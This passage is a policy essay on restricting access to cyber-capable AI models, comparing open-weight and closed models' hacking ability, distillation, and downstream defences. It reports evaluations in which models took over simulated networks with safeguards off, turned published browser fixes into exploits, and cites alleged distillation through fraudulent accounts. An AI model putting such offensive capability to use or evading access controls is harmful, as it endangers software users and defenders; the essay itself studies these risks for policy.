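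OpenAI has two ways of helping people without giving them the unrestricted model. Security firms can use the model on their clients' behalf, so a hospital without vetted staff can still have its systems tested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes the second way, which is to offer tools that limit what the user can ask for. Defense Factory investigates flaws in a team's code and drafts repairs for the team's engineers to review. Red Team, still in early access, tests web applications within set boundaries.

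These seem like good ideas. A person who only wants his own code repaired doesn't need a model that will write an exploit for anything. But each security firm brings its own staff and contractors, and outsiders reached Mythos Preview through that kind of connection. The narrow tools are also less useful to a researcher looking for a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

### Who should choose the users

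A developer knows its model better than anyone and can see how people use it, but it also makes money from every customer it admits. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors at that price will expect a lot of customers. A serious attack would hurt the company too, but most of the damage would fall on people who were never its customers, so the company may accept more risk than they would.

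OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which customers it admits, because it now sells its own security tools and other security companies need its permission to use its strongest models. Members may not build Daybreak access into products for their customers, and firms that want to do outside work have to go through OpenAI's partner programme. These restrictions may be justified on safety grounds, and OpenAI does admit other security firms as partners. But a rival that OpenAI turned down could not find out whether safety was the reason.

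There are good reasons to let a government object to particular applicants. It doesn't profit from the sales, and voters can remove it, at least in principle. Its intelligence agencies may also know that an innocent-looking applicant works for a hostile state, which a company couldn't learn from a passport.

They are weaker reasons to let the government pick users one at a time, which OpenAI, Representative Lori Trahan and civil-liberties groups all opposed. OpenAI's objection is partly self-interested, since it loses every customer the White House leaves out. Trahan and the civil-liberties groups had no product to sell, so their objections count for more.

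Without published criteria, officials can favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and nobody can prove it. Applicants also don't know what to change to qualify. Even honest officials will tend to choose large, familiar organisations, because few people would blame them for approving a well-known bank.

Foreign defenders would be especially vulnerable to losing access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the institutions with access to its cyber models. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from the router maker MikroTik, which has released fixes. During a trade dispute with Europe, the White House could cut off such a team without suspecting any misuse. Owners of MikroTik routers, including Americans, would then be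 less safe.

The voluntary review in the June order is easier to defend than having officials select users. In the review, officials have at most 30 days to judge a model's abilities and safeguards. Selecting users requires them to judge companies and people, and politics can influence those judgments far more easily.

A fairer arrangement would separate making the rules from applying them. The government could publish the conditions for using a model at the Critical level, and developers could apply them to everyone, American or foreign. An outside auditor could check a sample of approvals and refusals. Anyone turned down could ask for a reason and appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer.

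An appeal would help the thousand honest people rejected in the screening example, but it would also give rejected attackers a second try. They could learn what to hide from a detailed reason for their rejection. Whoever hears the appeal therefore needs better evidence than the first check used, such as a call to the applicant's employer or a record of flaws the applicant has reported. Gathering this evidence would be too slow and expensive for all 100,000 applicants, but manageable for the 1,000 or so who fail.

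## How long a restriction lasts before open models catch up

An attacker whom OpenAI keeps out of Daybreak can wait until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, then use that model without an identity check. A restriction therefore delays attackers, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

Suppose a new model can exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives it only to defenders. Each month they repair a fixed share of the flaws that remain. When open models catch up, this many are left:

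| Share repaired each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 656 | 478 |
| 30% | 240 | 82 |

If defenders fix nothing during the delay, it only postpones the attacks. Defenders who fix 30 per cent of the flaws each month for four months are safer at the end than those who fix 10 per cent each month for seven. This example leaves out the new flaws that programmers add in the meantime.

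### Two estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. To measure the gap for each day in that period, it took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

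"Not significantly better" is a lenient test for open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public scores, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. The second reason matters a great deal here because restricted models are the kind that may be missing.

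The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap only for cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and compared its results with those of closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier than V4-Pro.

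AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over completely. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, so the top of AISI's range fits only GLM-5.2.

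AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against applying the result to other fields, such as biology. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

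Epoch and AISI found opposite trends. Epoch found that the gap in general capabilities had grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had shrunk from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. Both could be right, since they measured different skills in different ways, but neither trend is firm enough to extrapolate far.

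### Had an open model matched Mythos Preview by December?

Anthropic announced and restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between early August and early November. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict this, because the open models it tested had caught up only with models from before Mythos Preview's large jump.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack. An open model that matches it only at finding flaws has therefore not caught up.

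Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the first serious candidate to catch up, but it fell short. In July, British and American government testers tried it on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and its safeguards did not hinder them. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days earlier than planned and about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

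*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded GLM-5.3 had reached this level. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a free competitor as dangerous, and it also criticised the model's weak safeguards in its report. But it knows Mythos Preview better than anyone, and the finding is awkward for it because it had restricted its own model.

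Some independent evidence comes from an October report summarised on Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to copy files from their computer. This is close to the ability that worried Anthropic, though a published fix shows the attacker where to look, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws without that help.

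Epoch's cyber index is harder to interpret because the lag can be counted from two dates. On 16 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the top open model, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on the index. Counting back from the release of the model's weights matches it to the frontier of late January to late February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from Epoch's post matches it to the frontier of mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview.

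Later tests also favour the open models, but they measure different things. The security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and tried seven models on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, ahead of all five closed models, none of which came from Anthropic. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, against 81 per cent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use.

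By December 2026, an open model had probably matched at least much of what Anthropic restricted in April, and GLM-5.3 may have done so near the early end of the predicted range. The evidence of a match is weaker for carrying out long attacks without help and for finding new flaws on the scale that Mythos Preview did.

An attacker also needs hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rent machines. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. An attacker who wants to leave no record with a hosting company may therefore be restricted until about April 2027.

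Meanwhile, the closed models had improved again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network, Zero Energy, with much better defences and no attack path planted in advance. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical takeover by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

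This result also suggests that the small gap in the Vals test may be misleading, because two models can score almost the same on a network that is fairly easy for both and still be far apart on a harder one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the same lag of four to seven months holds, an open model would match its strength between early January and early April 2027.

### Why open models catch up

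The computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls over time. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the original GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch's general index. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about a fifth as many, and it scores 146. Better methods and data account for the difference, and later developers can learn many of them from published papers and weights. Later developers also know from the start that the result is possible, so they avoid spending money on some dead ends.

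A large improvement does not always require a new model. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai also reports that cyber skills developed faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. The two releases were only about two months apart.

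Developers can also use distillation, in which they train their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. They write a large set of questions and save the stronger model's answers, ideally including the steps of its reasoning. The stronger model's developer may have paid for millions of failed attempts to find out what works, but the imitator pays only for the successful examples. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens.

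In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers that month. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

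Graphistry's suspicion is not proof, because the internet now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and one model can come to resemble another without deliberate copying. Logs of fraudulent accounts are better evidence, but the company making the accusation holds them.

Distillation may also slow the spread of dangerous skills, because an imitator can't collect exploits as training examples from a closed model that refuses to write them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on the exploit tests. But the protection is limited, because the imitator can still copy general programming skill, which is where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from.

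Access controls can make distillation harder by limiting how many answers each user receives and catching people who open many accounts. Dario Amodei wants such measures, along with controls on chip exports, to keep American companies far enough ahead of Chinese ones that they have room to slow down for safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody she spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Without an answer, "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse for not regulating, and a longer lead would help defenders only if they used the extra time.

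### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before a new capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She thinks that permanently preventing such a capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls, because each year more people can afford to build it. A government that expects restrictions to expire can prepare by repairing software, training staff and buying equipment while few attackers have the capability. AISI makes a similar argument about defenders with early access to the best closed models.

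Project Glasswing is the clearest example of this approach. Its record is mixed because its members found serious flaws faster than people could check and fix them. If most of those flaws were still unfixed when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders wasted much of the delay. Toner's argument would also be weaker if the gap shrank to a few weeks, since a hospital cannot replace its old computers in that time.

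*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, and mentions reports that emergency responders were overstretched. The wave could be a sign that defenders were working hard rather than failing, since a disclosure usually means that somebody is trying to fix the flaw.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who sees benefits in open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. After Black October he still largely agreed, but he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

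His evidence doesn't settle what would have happened in April. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. We would expect a quiet September if the restriction was never necessary, but also if it gave defenders enough time to repair the most dangerous flaws. To tell which, someone would have to count how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit were still open in April and closed by August.

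### Defences that don't depend on the model

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider restricting models a brittle basis for safety, because the protection can disappear for everyone at once when a single capable copy gets out. They would put the main defences downstream, where attacks do their damage. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the resulting message went to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank. A filter that stops the message works equally well whether the fraudster used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

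Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Open models can also save defenders money. In the Vals test, an attack cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, and a small organisation testing its own network would make the same saving.

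Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replied that Delangue was overstating this, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch's Firefox experiment supports Papadatos. Mozilla had written and published the fixes, but anyone with GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 could use them to work out how to attack users who hadn't received them yet. Downstream defence therefore requires delivering fixes almost as soon as they exist. Browsers can get close to that, but many hospitals and factories run software that nobody updates for years.

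The Zero Energy result is a further warning, since the network had many of the protections that experts recommend. But it had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show that a well-run organisation would lose to an attacker. The case for relying on downstream defences would be much weaker if open models regularly got past such staff, or if losses kept rising among organisations that install every update promptly.

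Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner all expect capabilities to spread and want society to become more resilient. They disagree about whether a delay of several months is worth its drawbacks, including the honest researchers it shuts out and the power it gives a few companies. For cyberattacks, the delay seems worthwhile when a model's abilities jump suddenly and there are many flaws to repair, but hard to justify once a free model can do the same things.

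### Harms that defenders may not be able to repair

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for both approaches because, as Sotos argued, a remedy may reach people too late. If defenders can do little in advance, this case belongs in the first row of the table above, where the danger is as large after even a seven-month delay as it was before.

People who hold this view therefore have good reason to want permanent restrictions. But a single company can't provide those, because another developer may publish an equivalent model. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not cover open ones so far, and many of the leading open models come from China. A lasting restriction would need limits that bind developers of open models in several countries, or a reliable way to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

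The argument would be weaker if much stronger models gave novices no more help than the models of 2025 did in the laboratory trial, which was modest at most, because there would be less to restrict. It would also be weaker if defence improved more than pessimists expect, which could happen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders whichever model the customer used, and stockpiled masks and better ventilation work against a virus that nobody has identified yet. Measures like these would move biology out of the first row of the table, and the months that a restriction provides could be used to put them in place.
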